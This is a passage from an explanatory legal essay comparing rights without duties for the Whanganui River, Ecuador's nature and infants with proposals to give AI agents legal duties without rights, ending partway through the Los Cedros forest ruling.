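# Rights without duties for rivers, ecosystems and infants, and what they imply for AI

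## Two ways in which rights and duties can be linked

In most legal systems an ordinary adult has both rights and duties. A newborn baby also has rights, New Zealand law treats the Whanganui River as a person, and Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, but none of these can follow a rule. Lawyers often describe them as cases of rights without duties. They now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because a group of legal scholars has proposed the reverse for AI, duties without rights, and has cited children and features of the environment as evidence that the law can separate rights from duties.

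*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the person the agent works for. AI agents here are systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. But AI systems currently have no legal duties to breach. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to follow it, because no law applies to them. The proposed remedy is a new legal category, the legal actor. An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes its actions to it and imposes duties on it. Human adults meet this definition too. But the definition doesn't require rights, so an AI could be a legal actor with duties and no rights, which would be new.

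O'Keefe finds weaknesses in the shortcut of asking whether a human who did the same thing as an AI agent would have broken the law. AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would then have no human equivalent to reason from. The shortcut also fits poorly with the rule that makes employers liable for certain wrongs by their employees. That rule applies only if the employee actually committed a wrong, so applying it to the people behind an AI agent requires that the agent had a duty it could breach.

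Other writers would rather not give AI systems duties without rights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a system that attaches every obligation to an existing legal person and bars the registration of any agent set up to act on its own behalf. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, count duties without rights among the "hybrid" statuses that they expect to make the law incoherent, though they tentatively favour full personhood for some advanced future systems.

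Another worry is that if AI is given duties, rights will follow. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, sees significant momentum towards legal rights for AI, at least in some jurisdictions. Ehrett expects such rights to cause harm, because AI companies could escape liability for what their systems do and developers could entrench their political power. Ehrett also describes a 2017 European Parliament resolution that floated "electronic persons" as an incremental step, although that resolution dealt with paying for damage and not with free-standing rights. O'Keefe and colleagues take the worry seriously, granting in a footnote that there may be "a strong temptation" to give AI agents rights once the agents matter economically and socially. O'Keefe thinks imposing duties would make it easier to grant rights later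 but would not create any obligation to do so.

### Some legal vocabulary

A right in the strict sense, which lawyers call a claim-right, is always held against somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* gives the standard definition: X has a claim-right against Y that Y do something if and only if Y is under a duty to X to do it. For example, a householder who has hired a painter has a right that the painter paint the house. People also use "right" more loosely, for a permission (walking down a public street) or a legal power (making a will). Claim-rights matter most here because their definition includes a duty.

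A duty is a legal requirement to do or not do something, such as a driver's duty to stop at a red light. Liability means being answerable for a harm, a debt or a breach, usually by paying. A driver who ignores the light and hits a parked car is liable for the repair. A person can also be liable for harm caused by something that has breached no duty. When a dog bites a visitor, for example, its owner may have to pay, in some places even without being at fault.

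A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. A company that runs a bakery can own its ovens, sue a customer who does not pay, and owe rent. A baby is also a legal person. Definitions vary in a way that matters for AI. O'Keefe and colleagues follow a law dictionary in which a person has rights *and* duties. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing blame for harm done by AI, defines personhood as the capacity to hold rights *or* bear duties. An AI agent that owed duties but held no rights would be a person under the second definition but not the first, so some of the disagreement over the proposal would be about what "person" means.

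Many legal persons cannot act for themselves, so they need a representative, a human or an office that exercises rights and performs duties in their name. The bakery company cannot sign a lease, so a director signs it. A baby injured by a careless driver cannot sue, so a parent sues on its behalf, and any money awarded belongs to the baby. This point is important to Alexander and colleagues, who distinguish beings that are persons in their own right from those that are persons only through the will and agency of others. They put rivers in the second group. On their account, creating a legal person for a river amounts to assigning special roles to a group of people.

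### Correlativity and the same-holder claim

People often say that rights and duties go together. The phrase covers two quite different claims.

A baby has a right not to be hit, so everyone else has a duty not to hit the baby. This is an example of correlativity, the principle that a claim-right in one party comes with a duty on another. Correlativity has no bearing on what the baby owes other people.

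The same-holder claim is that whoever holds rights must also owe duties. If it is true, a baby who has a right not to be hit must also owe a duty to someone. The converse claim is that whoever owes duties must also hold rights.

A baby who owes nothing is therefore consistent with correlativity, because other people owe the duties that match the baby's rights. The baby's case conflicts only with the same-holder claim. An AI agent with duties and no rights is also consistent with correlativity, since its duty not to defraud a customer matches the customer's right against it. Its case conflicts with the converse of the same-holder claim. These logical points do not settle whether giving an AI agent duties without rights would be fair, stable or useful.

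In 2014 a New York appeals court relied on the same-holder claim when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, on the ground that a rights holder must bear duties in return. Chesterman reports in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that critics found this reasoning circular, since infants and people in comas bear no such duties but are still legal persons.

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) had distinguished these ideas long before in *The Right and the Good*, where he observed that "rights and duties are correlative" could mean any of four logically independent claims. Two of them together make up correlativity: if A has a right against B then B has a duty to A, and if B has a duty to A then A has a right against B. The other two link a right and a duty held by the same party: if A has a right against B then A has a duty to B, and if A has a duty to B then A has a right against B.

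Ross showed that nobody who believes in duties to animals can accept all four. Suppose an owner has a duty to a horse not to starve it. If having a duty to someone always brought a right against them, the owner would have a right against the horse, and by correlativity the horse would have a duty to the owner. Ross thought it clear that animals have no duties, because they are not moral agents, so he rejected the step from the owner's duty to the owner's right. Similarly, if every duty to someone gives them a right, the horse has a right to food, and if every holder of a right owes a duty in return, the horse again owes something to its owner. Here Ross was less sure what to reject. He leaned towards denying that animals have rights, because they cannot make a claim, but admitted that this was "not at all clear". He found infants harder still, since they will owe duties later. The law deals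 with the inability to make a claim by having a representative make it.

Ross's argument supports the AI proposal less than it might seem. It concerns morality, and only the relation between two parties. The owner has no right against the horse but still has plenty of rights against other people. The example therefore doesn't show that an entity could have duties to many people and rights against nobody.

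Correlativity is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which a law gives a dead person's children a right to part of the estate before any court has appointed an executor. Until the appointment, the children have a right but nobody has the matching duty. The example raises a question about when someone else's duty begins, but it gives no reason to think that the children owe anything.

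### Four combinations, and two kinds of duty

If holding rights and owing duties are separate matters, there are four possible combinations.

| | Owes duties | Owes no duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds rights** | A competent adult | An infant, on the usual picture |
| **Holds no rights** | The proposed AI legal actor | A stone |

When most people talk about rights, they have competent adults in mind. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* (1974), described the familiar right as one competent adult's claim against another. AI systems are currently in the same cell as the stone. According to *Operational Agency*, they are property under present law, with no rights and no duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would move capable agents into the cell for duties alone. Critics fear that agents would then be moved into the adult's cell and given rights as well.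 The duties-only cell also describes enslaved people, who by law had duties and no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this terrible history and reject slavery as a model for anything.

The infant's place in the grid needs a qualification, because a baby who inherits a flat may owe tax on the rent. The river has duties too, since New Zealand's statute gives it "duties, and liabilities" along with its rights. Whether these examples count against the idea of rights without duties depends on the kind of duty meant.

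A conduct duty is a duty about how its bearer behaves, such as the duty not to hit people or to stop at a red light. It makes sense only for a bearer that can follow rules. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want AI agents to have duties of this kind, and their argument depends on the agents' ability to follow rules. They write that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

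An ownership duty comes with holding property or money. Tax is the clearest example. The bearer need not understand anything, because a representative can do everything the duty requires. A guardian can fulfil a baby's tax duty by filing the return and paying from the baby's money. A duty not to hit people is different, because no representative can refrain on the bearer's behalf. A duty to repair a dangerous wall is also an ownership duty, even though it involves physical work, because it comes with owning the wall and the owner can send a builder.

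The law already places ownership duties on some entities that are not legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes Spanish "entities without legal personhood", such as pension funds and the communities formed by the owners of flats in a building. They have their own tax numbers, may hold assets separate from those of their members, and can face lawsuits and fines in their own name. British authorised unit trusts, a kind of investment fund, work in a similar way through a manager or trustee. Hernandez Delgado takes these examples as evidence that the law could treat AI agents as actors without making them persons, perhaps with a reserved budget for paying fines. They are good evidence that such an entity can pay fines, but weaker evidence that it can obey the law, because a pension fund never has to decide whether to follow an instruction, and the proposal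 for AI centres on that decision.

Ships raise the same difficulty. Maritime law lets the authorities arrest a ship and a claimant sue it, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws a parallel with AI agents that have no identifiable owner. O'Keefe and colleagues think such proceedings are really about the people with an interest in the ship. Either way, the ship has some value that can go towards the debt, whereas an AI agent may have none. Chesterman writes that if a self-driving car were its own legal person and owned nothing, ordering it to pay damages would be "an empty formality". An agent of that kind might be in the opposite position to the baby, able to obey a conduct duty but without the means to meet an ownership duty.

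The first question is whether rights and duties must go together, or whether the law can give an entity either without the other. Rivers, ecosystems and infants are the main evidence, and it matters which kind of duty each of them lacks. The second question is how the answer affects the slippery-slope argument against giving AI duties, which is that a first step is unwise because it makes a later, unwanted step more likely or even unavoidable. Chesterman notes that the circle of legal personality widens slowly and "rarely shrinks", so a mistake might be hard to undo. But it is not obvious whether the existing cases strengthen or weaken the slippery-slope argument. Someone who fears AI rights could be reassured that a river has rights without duties, because this suggests that neither has to lead to the other. The same person could also be alarmed that the river got its rights without being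 able to do anything.

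## The Whanganui River, a legal person whose duties others perform

The Whanganui River flows 290 kilometres from the slopes of Mount Tongariro, in the centre of New Zealand's North Island, to the Tasman Sea. In 2017 it became a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. A two-person office called Te Pou Tupua exercises its rights and performs its duties.

### How a dispute over ownership produced a legal person

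Several Māori tribes, or iwi, have interests in the river. Whanganui Iwi, whose claim led to the 2017 law, have lived along its banks for nearly a thousand years. Kelly (2020), in *Does Self-Determination Flow from the Conferral of Legal Personhood*, explains that they regard the river as an ancestor and a single living being. In 1840 fourteen Whanganui chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori authority over their property and treasures. The Crown (the government) nevertheless came to treat the river bed as its own. It bought land beside the river in 1848 and relied on an English rule that the owner of a bank also owns the bed to the middle of the stream. In 1903 Parliament, without consulting the iwi, deemed the beds of all navigable rivers to have always belonged to the Crown.

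The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* includes the Crown's acknowledgements of much of what went wrong. From the mid-1880s, the Crown removed eel and lamprey weirs so that steamboats could pass, and some members of the iwi who tried to protect the weirs received criminal convictions. The Crown and others took large amounts of gravel from the riverbed. The Tongariro power scheme later diverted the river's headwaters to generate electricity, and the Crown failed to consult the iwi about it.

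Whanganui Iwi fought over the river bed in the courts from 1938 to 1962, in one of the longest cases in New Zealand's legal history. They had to argue for title to the bed because English law gave them no way to claim the river as a whole. The Native Land Court found for them, the Supreme Court found for the Crown in 1949, a Royal Commission supported the iwi in 1950, and the Court of Appeal ended the case in the Crown's favour in 1962. In 1990 the iwi took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty. The Tribunal concluded in 1999 that they had never willingly given the river up. Years of negotiation led to a deed of settlement in August 2014, which Parliament made law in March 2017.

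The river became a legal person as a compromise between the Crown and Whanganui Iwi, who disagreed about who owned it. Hardcastle (2014), in *Turbulent times*, a prize-winning student essay written while the law was still in preparation, suggests that the Crown may have agreed to personhood to keep the iwi from gaining ownership. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, also describe a compromise, and point out that the iwi still do not own the river. Nothing in the settlement depends on whether the river can understand or follow a rule.

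### What section 14 gives the river

Under section 14 of the Act, Te Awa Tupua "has all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The deed of settlement, *Ruruku Whakatupua* (2014), uses almost the same words. The river therefore has legal duties as well as rights. The phrase "rights without duties" better describes nature's position in Ecuador, where the constitution gives rights to nature and duties to people.

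Neither document lists the river's duties. The river has whatever duties any legal person in its position would have. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land*, a guide for the public, suggests a comparison with companies. If the river signed a contract with a surveyor, it would presumably owe the surveyor's fee, as a company would.

Under section 14, Te Pou Tupua must exercise the river's rights and powers, perform its duties and take responsibility for its liabilities, all in the river's name. This includes signing the river's contracts and paying its fees. Section 18 describes the office as "the human face of Te Awa Tupua". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one of the office's two members, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three years. Section 19 requires Te Pou Tupua to act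 in the interests of the river, and the deed requires the two members to act jointly and "for no other purpose", so they are not delegates of whoever nominated them.

Te Pou Tupua performs the duties that the river owes to others, such as paying the surveyor. It also has duties of its own that benefit the river, such as protecting the river's health. Each year it must publish a report with audited accounts for itself and for the river, so a large debt in the river's name ought to appear there.

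Even if the river's representative, Te Pou Tupua, consents to a project in writing, section 63 of the river's Act requires the authority to consider the project's effects on the river. Normally, under New Zealand's planning statute, the Resource Management Act 1991, a person who would be affected by a project can approve it in writing, and the authority then disregards the effects on that person.

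#### Duties on officials

Part of what the river gained is a set of duties on public officials. Section 12 recognises the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and its "physical and metaphysical elements". Section 13 sets out four values, together called Tupua te Kawa. Section 15 requires officials to take this status and these values into account, and the duty is stronger for some decisions than for others. A regional council preparing a plan that affects the river must "recognise and provide for" them. When it decides a single permit application, it has the weaker duty to "have particular regard to" them. In both cases the council must explain in its written decision how it complied.

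These duties are limited. Officials may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, but they don't have to. Under section 16, the Act doesn't limit existing private property rights in the river or change anyone's rights to the water, fish or plants, unless it expressly provides otherwise. It also leaves other legislation in force.

#### The bed without the water

The river's most substantial right is ownership of land. Section 41 transferred the Crown-owned parts of the river bed to Te Awa Tupua, along with the Crown's gravel, sand and shingle. The transfer excluded roads, railway infrastructure, structures, land the Crown holds for public works, the coastal part of the bed, and parts in private hands. Hardcastle puts the Crown's share at about 230 of the river's 290 kilometres, and finds it odd that under the plan the river would own part of itself.

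Where the transferred riverbed had been part of a national park, a reserve or a conservation area, section 42 restored that status straight away, and the conservation rules apply in place of the powers that Te Pou Tupua would otherwise have as landowner. Section 43 prohibits selling, giving away or mortgaging the transferred bed while it remains part of the river, but allows leases of less than 35 years.

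The river does not own its water. Under section 46, the transfer created no property in water, fish or wildlife. A company doesn't need the consent of Te Pou Tupua to take, dam, divert or discharge into the water, and Te Pou Tupua can at most be an "affected person" in the planning process. Someone who wants to use the bed may need its consent. The settlement also preserved existing permits and the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies, so it did not itself undo the diversion of the headwaters. Collins and Esterling think that not owning the water is arguably the most significant limit on the river's powers. Kelly, considering the iwi's position, similarly finds that the Act recognises their culture prominently but does much less for their ability to govern.

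Many duties follow from owning property. A person who owns no land has no duty to maintain land and owes no tax on rent from it. Parliament made such duties possible for the river by giving it land and money, and then had to decide which ones the river should bear.

### Five debts, and who pays them

Suppose five bills reach Te Pou Tupua in one month, all concerning a stretch of river bed that the Crown owned until the settlement. A regulator wants someone to clean up ground contaminated while the Crown owned it. A jetty from the 1950s has collapsed onto a boat. A neighbour has won damages over a landing stage that Te Pou Tupua recently allowed on the bed. The tax office asks about income from a lease. The district council has sent a demand for rates, the local property tax.

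| Debt | Who pays | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up of contamination from the Crown's time as owner | The Crown, if it was already liable; the river does not | Section 56; Schedule 5, clauses 1(a) and 2(a)(i) |
| Damage from a jetty older than the transfer | Probably the jetty's owner, or the Crown if it was already liable; the river does not | Sections 41(2), 46(2) and 56; Schedule 5, clauses 1(b) and 2(a)(ii) |
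| A new liability that Te Pou Tupua cannot afford | Te Pou Tupua as far as it can; the Crown and the iwi's trust may help | Section 21(2); Schedule 5, clause 3 |
| Income tax | Usually nobody, because the income is exempt; otherwise Te Pou Tupua and the river together | Sections 25 and 26 |
| Local rates on the bed | Nobody | Schedule 5, clause 4 |

The river is not liable for any contamination that happened while the Crown held the land, whoever caused it. The Crown keeps only "any existing liabilities it may have". If a private factory polluted the bed in 1970 and the Crown was never legally responsible for cleaning it up, the settlement does not make the Crown responsible now, and the regulator would have to look for the factory's owner.

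The jetty never became the river's property, because the transfer left out structures and the Act preserves the existing ownership of lawful structures on the bed. Its owner is therefore the obvious person to pay for the boat. Schedule 5 also frees the river from liability for activities authorised before the transfer and for public access to the river, including navigation.

No exclusion covers the landing stage, because Te Pou Tupua allowed it after the transfer. Section 21 makes Te Pou Tupua responsible for the river's liabilities, but the two people who hold the office are not personally liable if they acted in good faith and within their functions. Under *Ruruku Whakatupua*, the Crown contributes NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards the office's costs. That money also has to cover fees, advisers and administration.

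The river has a much larger sum in a fund called Te Korotete, which the Crown started with NZ$30 million. But section 59 requires Te Pou Tupua to distribute the Crown's contribution through a competitive process, and the fund's purpose is to support the river's health and well-being. Te Pou Tupua may, however, spend the income from the fund and money from other sources on the costs of performing its functions. One of those functions is to act as landowner, so this money could arguably go towards the neighbour's damages. A creditor could recover very little from the bed, since nobody may sell or mortgage it.

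If the money runs out, clause 3 of Schedule 5 requires Te Pou Tupua to notify the Minister of Finance, the Minister for Land Information and the trustees of Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi. They must consider any proposals that the ministers or trustees make, and they may agree to help, on conditions, but nobody has to agree. The deed states more directly that the Crown "may in its discretion" provide assistance. The neighbour could therefore hold a valid judgment against the river and still not receive the full amount. Chesterman's self-driving car with no assets is a more extreme case of the same problem.

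The tax rules go further than representation. Section 25 treats Te Awa Tupua and Te Pou Tupua as the same person for tax purposes, whereas a guardian who files a baby's tax return does not become the taxpayer. The river's income, spending and supplies of goods and services all count as Te Pou Tupua's, but the tax office can still pursue either of them for the whole of any tax owed.

In practice, income tax should rarely be due, because section 26 added an exemption for Te Pou Tupua's income to the general tax law. The one exception is money that Te Pou Tupua spends outside the purposes of the river framework, which the law treats as taxable income. This rule discourages the representative from misusing the river's money, and the river itself has no part in deciding how to spend it.

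The council's rates demand is a mistake, because the river's bed is fully exempt, but the exemption covers only the bed. The deed allows the river to acquire other land, and if it bought an office building in town, this clause would not exempt the building from rates.

Of the five bills, only the one for the landing stage is likely to cost the river much. Even so, the detail in Schedule 5 suggests that the word "liabilities" in section 14 has a real legal purpose. Landowners can ordinarily face claims over contaminated ground or dangerous structures, and the negotiators evidently expected the river to face them too. If the river could not owe anything, there would have been no reason to write exclusions or to provide for a debt it cannot pay.

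All five debts involve ownership duties, which a representative can perform completely. Section 14 is worded broadly enough to include conduct duties as well, such as a duty not to deceive the other party to a contract. But the river could break such a duty only through Te Pou Tupua, just as a company can deceive a customer only through its staff. The rule could guide only the behaviour of the two people in that office, because the river will flow the same way whatever its duties are.

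### Does the river owe its people anything?

So far "duty" has meant something that a court or a tax office might enforce. Whanganui Iwi understand the relationship between people and river differently, and New Zealand's Parliament wrote parts of that understanding into the Act. The first of the four values in section 13 is that the river "supports and sustains" the natural resources within it and the health and well-being of the iwi and other communities. The third is that the iwi and their constituent groups, called hapū, have an "inalienable connection with, and responsibility to" the river. In this relationship, the river provides food, travel and spiritual support, and the people look after it.

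Collins and Esterling explain the people's side through two Māori concepts. Whanaungatanga means kinship, which extends beyond living people to ancestors, the environment and the spiritual world. Kaitiakitanga is an obligation to nurture and care. Since the river is an ancestor, people care for it as a relative, and they no more own it than they own their family.

The legal text also describes the river's side of the relationship, though less prominently. *Ruruku Whakatupua* describes Tupua te Kawa as a natural law that "binds the people to the River and the River to the people". The most specific passage is a statement by Whanganui Iwi in Schedule 8 of the Act. The river has more than 240 named rapids between Taumarunui and the sea, and the hapū hold that a kaitiaki, a spiritual guardian, lives in each one. Each guardian "is responsible for maintaining the lifeforce" of the river, and therefore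 the health and well-being of the river and its people. In return, the hapū are collectively responsible for maintaining the life force of the rapids. The deed also suggests that what the river gives depends on how people behave, since it explains the name of the river's fund by reference to Maru, a deity with the power to provide "where kawa is maintained", meaning where people keep to the proper customs.

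The claim that the river has no obligations is, in one respect, an outsider's reading. Describing the river as protected and owing nothing in return assumes two separate parties, only one of which gives anything. On the iwi's account, the river has been giving all along. The two parties may also not be fully separate. The Act includes the saying "I am the River and the River is me", and its fourth value describes Te Awa Tupua as made up of "many elements and communities". If the communities are part of Te Awa Tupua, then part of Te Awa Tupua can follow rules.

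But an obligation in this sense is different from a legal duty. The first value describes what the river does and sets no consequence if it fails to do it. Schedule 8 records what Whanganui Iwi hold to be true, and in section 82 the Crown recognises that statement without making it enforceable law. A family whose eel catch collapses could not take the river to court for failing to sustain them. So the Māori values are good evidence that the river takes part in some form of reciprocity, but weak evidence that it owes conduct duties in the legal sense. The people's responsibility to the river does have some legal effect, since officials must take the values into account in their decisions.

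Describing the relationship as one of rights and duties may also distort it. The iwi had spent 24 years in court arguing in terms that did not fit their understanding of the river, because the law recognised only a claim to its bed. Calling the guardian's task a "duty", and then finding it defective because nobody can sue over it, might repeat that mistake.

### Who pays when the river floods?

If the Whanganui floods a farm and damages its fences, the farmer might reasonably ask whether the river, now a legal person, should pay to repair them.

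Hardcastle considered the possible claims and thought most would fail. The essay predates the river's Act and is based on the bill for a similar law covering Te Urewera, a forested region that also became a legal person. But its analysis mostly concerns general rules, which the Act was not meant to change.

- *Trespass* requires an intention to do the act in question, and a river intends nothing.
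- *Negligence* fails for the same reason in Hardcastle's view. That is slightly too quick, because carelessness doesn't require intention. The claim still needs some conduct to compare with what a reasonable person would have done, and a river offers none.
- *Nuisance* gives a landowner no claim over water that flows naturally onto the land.
- *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, can make landowners liable for dangerous things that escape from their land, but only where they were using the land in a non-natural way. Water collecting in a river is about as natural as a use can be.
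- *Personal injury* claims run into New Zealand's accident compensation law, which bars them.

That leaves a small group of environmental offences that don't require a guilty mind. Hardcastle suggests that a court might, on a generous reading, find that a river blocked by debris had diverted water, or that a flooding river had discharged contaminants onto farmland. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that the event was beyond its control and that it dealt adequately with the effects. The second condition is hard to apply to a river, but Hardcastle tentatively suggests that whatever a river does with flood water may always count as adequate, since it can do nothing else.

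A claim about how people manage the river would have better prospects than one from the farmer with the broken fences, who has no human decision to complain about. Suppose Te Pou Tupua permits a badly designed structure on the riverbed, and the structure pushes flood water onto a neighbour's land. The neighbour would be complaining about a decision made by people who could have decided otherwise, and the river would be liable for it as a company is liable for its director's decisions.

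Hardcastle was also worried about an imbalance in the Te Urewera bill. Te Urewera could exercise its rights only as the bill provided, while its liabilities were "virtually unlimited", with exceptions only for rates, fire levies and old contamination. The river's Act is more protective because it adds exceptions for existing structures, existing activities and public access, and has the procedure for debts that Te Pou Tupua cannot pay. Hardcastle also doubted that the river would be able to sue, but Collins and Esterling, writing after the Act passed, state that it can sue those who harm it. The Act's text supports their view, because section 18 gives Te Pou Tupua "full capacity" and all the powers reasonably necessary for its purpose.

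The law leaves neighbouring landowners to bear the loss when the Whanganui gradually erodes its banks. Section 45 applies the ordinary rules on shifting river boundaries to the land beside the river. Under those rules, the boundary moves with the water when the change is gradual, so the owner loses land to erosion and gains it if the river retreats. A sudden change of course generally leaves the boundary where it was. Nobody pays compensation in any of these cases, and the rules are much older than the river's personhood.

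#### Christopher Stone's trust fund

The American law professor Christopher Stone had considered liability for natural objects in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the best-known early argument for giving them legal rights. He proposed that courts appoint guardians for forests, rivers and other natural objects, much as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. If a polluter damaged a stream, the guardian could sue, and the damages would go into a trust fund to repair the stream.

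In an aside, Stone added that an environment with rights might bear liabilities too. Rivers drown people and ruin crops, and forest fires spread to towns. Where a trust fund existed, it could compensate the victims. This would narrow the category of "acts of God", the natural disasters for which nobody has to pay. But Stone saw that it would be hard to decide what is responsible. When the Nile floods, the cause might be the river, the mountains, the snow or the whole water cycle.

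New Zealand's settlement resembles Stone's proposal in giving the river a representative and a fund. But the fund, Te Korotete, exists to improve the river's health, and compensating flood victims is not among its stated purposes. The Act partly answers the puzzle about the Nile by defining Te Awa Tupua to include the tributaries and connected lakes and wetlands. This definition settles which waters belong to the legal person, but not whether the river or the rain caused a flood.

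Stone's suggestion also shows that a liability can be useful without influencing the behaviour of whoever bears it. Making a river pay for a flood can't encourage it to take care, the way making a driver pay for careless driving does. It would only spread the cost of the flood, as insurance does, and perhaps give the river's guardians a reason to keep the channel clear. Whether money meant for restoring the river should be spent this way is a separate question.

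#### The Ganges and the Yamuna

In India, the question of who would pay became an argument against river personhood. In March 2017, the same month as New Zealand's Act, the High Court of the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, with rights, duties and liabilities. Later that month, Collins and Esterling report, it extended personality to an ecosystem of glaciers, lakes, forests and wetlands. The court named senior officials, including the state's chief secretary, to stand in the position of parents to the two rivers.

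The state government challenged the river ruling in the Supreme Court of India. One concern was that the Ganges and the Yamuna flow through several other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. Another was that if the rivers had liabilities and the chief secretary was their parent, people who lost property or relatives in a flood might sue the chief secretary, and the state might have to pay. In July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the ruling, which suspended its effect without deciding whether a river can owe damages.

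Uttarakhand's fear may have been exaggerated. A parent is not automatically liable for everything a child does, and a claimant would have had to show that the river or its officials had committed a legal wrong. But the state had reason to want the question of liability answered before a flood came. In New Zealand, the Crown and the iwi had negotiated the exclusions, the fund and the protection for office-holders before the river became a person. The officials in Uttarakhand were given their role by court order, without such a settlement.

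## Ecuador, where nature has rights and people have the duties

In September 2008 nearly two-thirds of Ecuador's voters approved a new constitution, the first in the world to give rights to nature. *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, Cepeda-Hanley's article for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for such rights, traces the change partly to decades of Indigenous organising. The constitution covers all of nature, not just one river as the Whanganui settlement did, and the duties that match nature's rights fall on people and the State.

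### What the constitution gives to nature

Article 10 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* (2008), in the Constitute Project's English translation, gives persons, communities, peoples and nations the rights that the constitution and international treaties guarantee them. Nature is "the subject of those rights that the Constitution recognizes for it". The wording for nature is narrower because it covers only the rights that the constitution lists.

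Most of that list is in a short chapter, articles 71 to 74.

- *Article 71* gives nature a right to have its existence respected, and a right to keep up and renew its natural cycles, its structure and the processes by which it works and evolves. Any person, community, people or nation can call on the authorities to enforce nature's rights.
- *Article 72* gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people. If an oil spill kills the fish in a lagoon, paying the people who fished there does not remove the duty to clean the lagoon.
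- *Article 73* tells the State to restrict activities that might lead to the extinction of species, the destruction of ecosystems or permanent changes to natural cycles.
- *Article 74* gives people a right to benefit from the environment, so the chapter on nature's rights ends with a human right to use nature.

Ecuador makes it easy to go to court for nature. Under article 86, anyone can bring a constitutional claim, orally and without a lawyer. The judge must presume that the claimant's allegations against a public institution are true unless the institution disproves them or supplies the relevant information. Cepeda-Hanley points out that a person suing for nature need not have suffered any harm, so someone in Quito could sue over a river they have never visited.

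### Who has the duties

Article 83 lists the duties of Ecuadorians, which include to "respect the rights of nature", pay taxes, raise their children and not be lazy. Article 9 gives foreigners in Ecuador the same duties. The State has the heaviest burden, since article 11 makes respecting and enforcing constitutional rights its supreme duty, and article 84 requires lawmakers to make ordinary laws conform to those rights.

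Neither the chapter on nature's rights nor the chapter on duties places any duty or liability on nature, and the wording of article 10 makes it hard to infer one. A New Zealand court could infer a new duty for the Whanganui River from section 14, which gives the river all the duties of a legal person, but Ecuadorian judges have no such general status to start from.

The preamble, however, celebrates nature as something "of which we are a part". In *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), on the Los Cedros forest, the Constitutional Court of Ecuador followed this wording and read nature in article 71 as including human beings. If so, some parts of nature do have duties, because people have them. The same puzzle came up with the Whanganui River and its communities. But article 83 gives duties to people as Ecuadorians, and it gives none to a volcano or a puma.

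### Rights without property

Because the Whanganui River owns land and money, New Zealand's Parliament had to decide who would pay its debts. That question doesn't arise in Ecuador, because the constitution gives nature no property. Article 1 makes non-renewable resources the property of the State, so the copper under a forest belongs to the State even though the forest has a right to exist. Article 12 makes water a national asset, and the Constitutional Court noted in the Los Cedros case that biodiversity is State property too.

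Nature in Ecuador has no land of its own, so an owner's duties, such as paying land tax, declaring rent or repairing a dangerous wall, do not arise. It also has no office like Te Pou Tupua to answer claims in its name. Anybody can bring a claim for nature, but these articles appoint nobody to receive a claim against it. The ordinary action for protecting constitutional rights, under article 88, can be brought against public authorities and, in some situations, private parties. If a river washed away a farmer's fences, the farmer would have to find a person or an institution to hold responsible.

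Ecuador is therefore a clearer case of rights without duties than New Zealand. Neither New Zealand's river nor Ecuador's nature can obey a conduct duty, but the river still has ownership duties, which its representative performs. Ecuador's nature has no duties, so it counts as a legal person only on the wider definition, which requires rights *or* duties.

The cost of this arrangement is that nature has no income and no permanent representative, so a forest in Ecuador needs somebody to volunteer.

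### How a forest's right became a ministry's duty

Los Cedros is a cloud forest of about 6,400 hectares in north-west Ecuador and has been a protected forest since 1994. By 2018 scientists had identified 178 species there ranging from near threatened to critically endangered. In March 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company, ENAMI, two concessions that overlapped the forest and covered 9,909 hectares in total. That December the environment ministry issued an environmental registration, the permit for projects with low environmental impact. ENAMI and a private company, Cornerstone, then began exploring for metals.

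In November 2018 the mayor and the legal representative of Cotacachi, the municipality where the forest lies, sued the environment minister and the general manager of ENAMI on the forest's behalf. A local judge rejected the case eight days later as a purely administrative matter. In June 2019 a provincial court ruled for the municipality, but only because the authorities had failed to consult the neighbouring communities. The Constitutional Court selected the case for review and considered the forest's own rights.

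#### What was wrong with the permits

The judges found that the environment ministry had issued the registration automatically after somebody entered the project's details into a computer system. Nobody at the ministry had used scientific information about the forest's species to analyse how the project might affect the forest's rights. The environmental management plan consisted mostly of copied legal rules. ENAMI argued that the permits showed the authorities had taken precautions, but the judges held that a permit cannot replace the studies that should come before it.

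They then applied the precautionary principle, which requires the State to act against some very serious risks even without proof that harm will occur. The principle applies when an activity risks serious and irreversible damage and scientists are uncertain about its effects. Los Cedros met both conditions because losing a single species could cause others to disappear, and no technical study had examined what metal mining would do to this forest. Those who wanted to mine bore the burden of proof, and they produced no specific evidence that the forest would survive unharmed.

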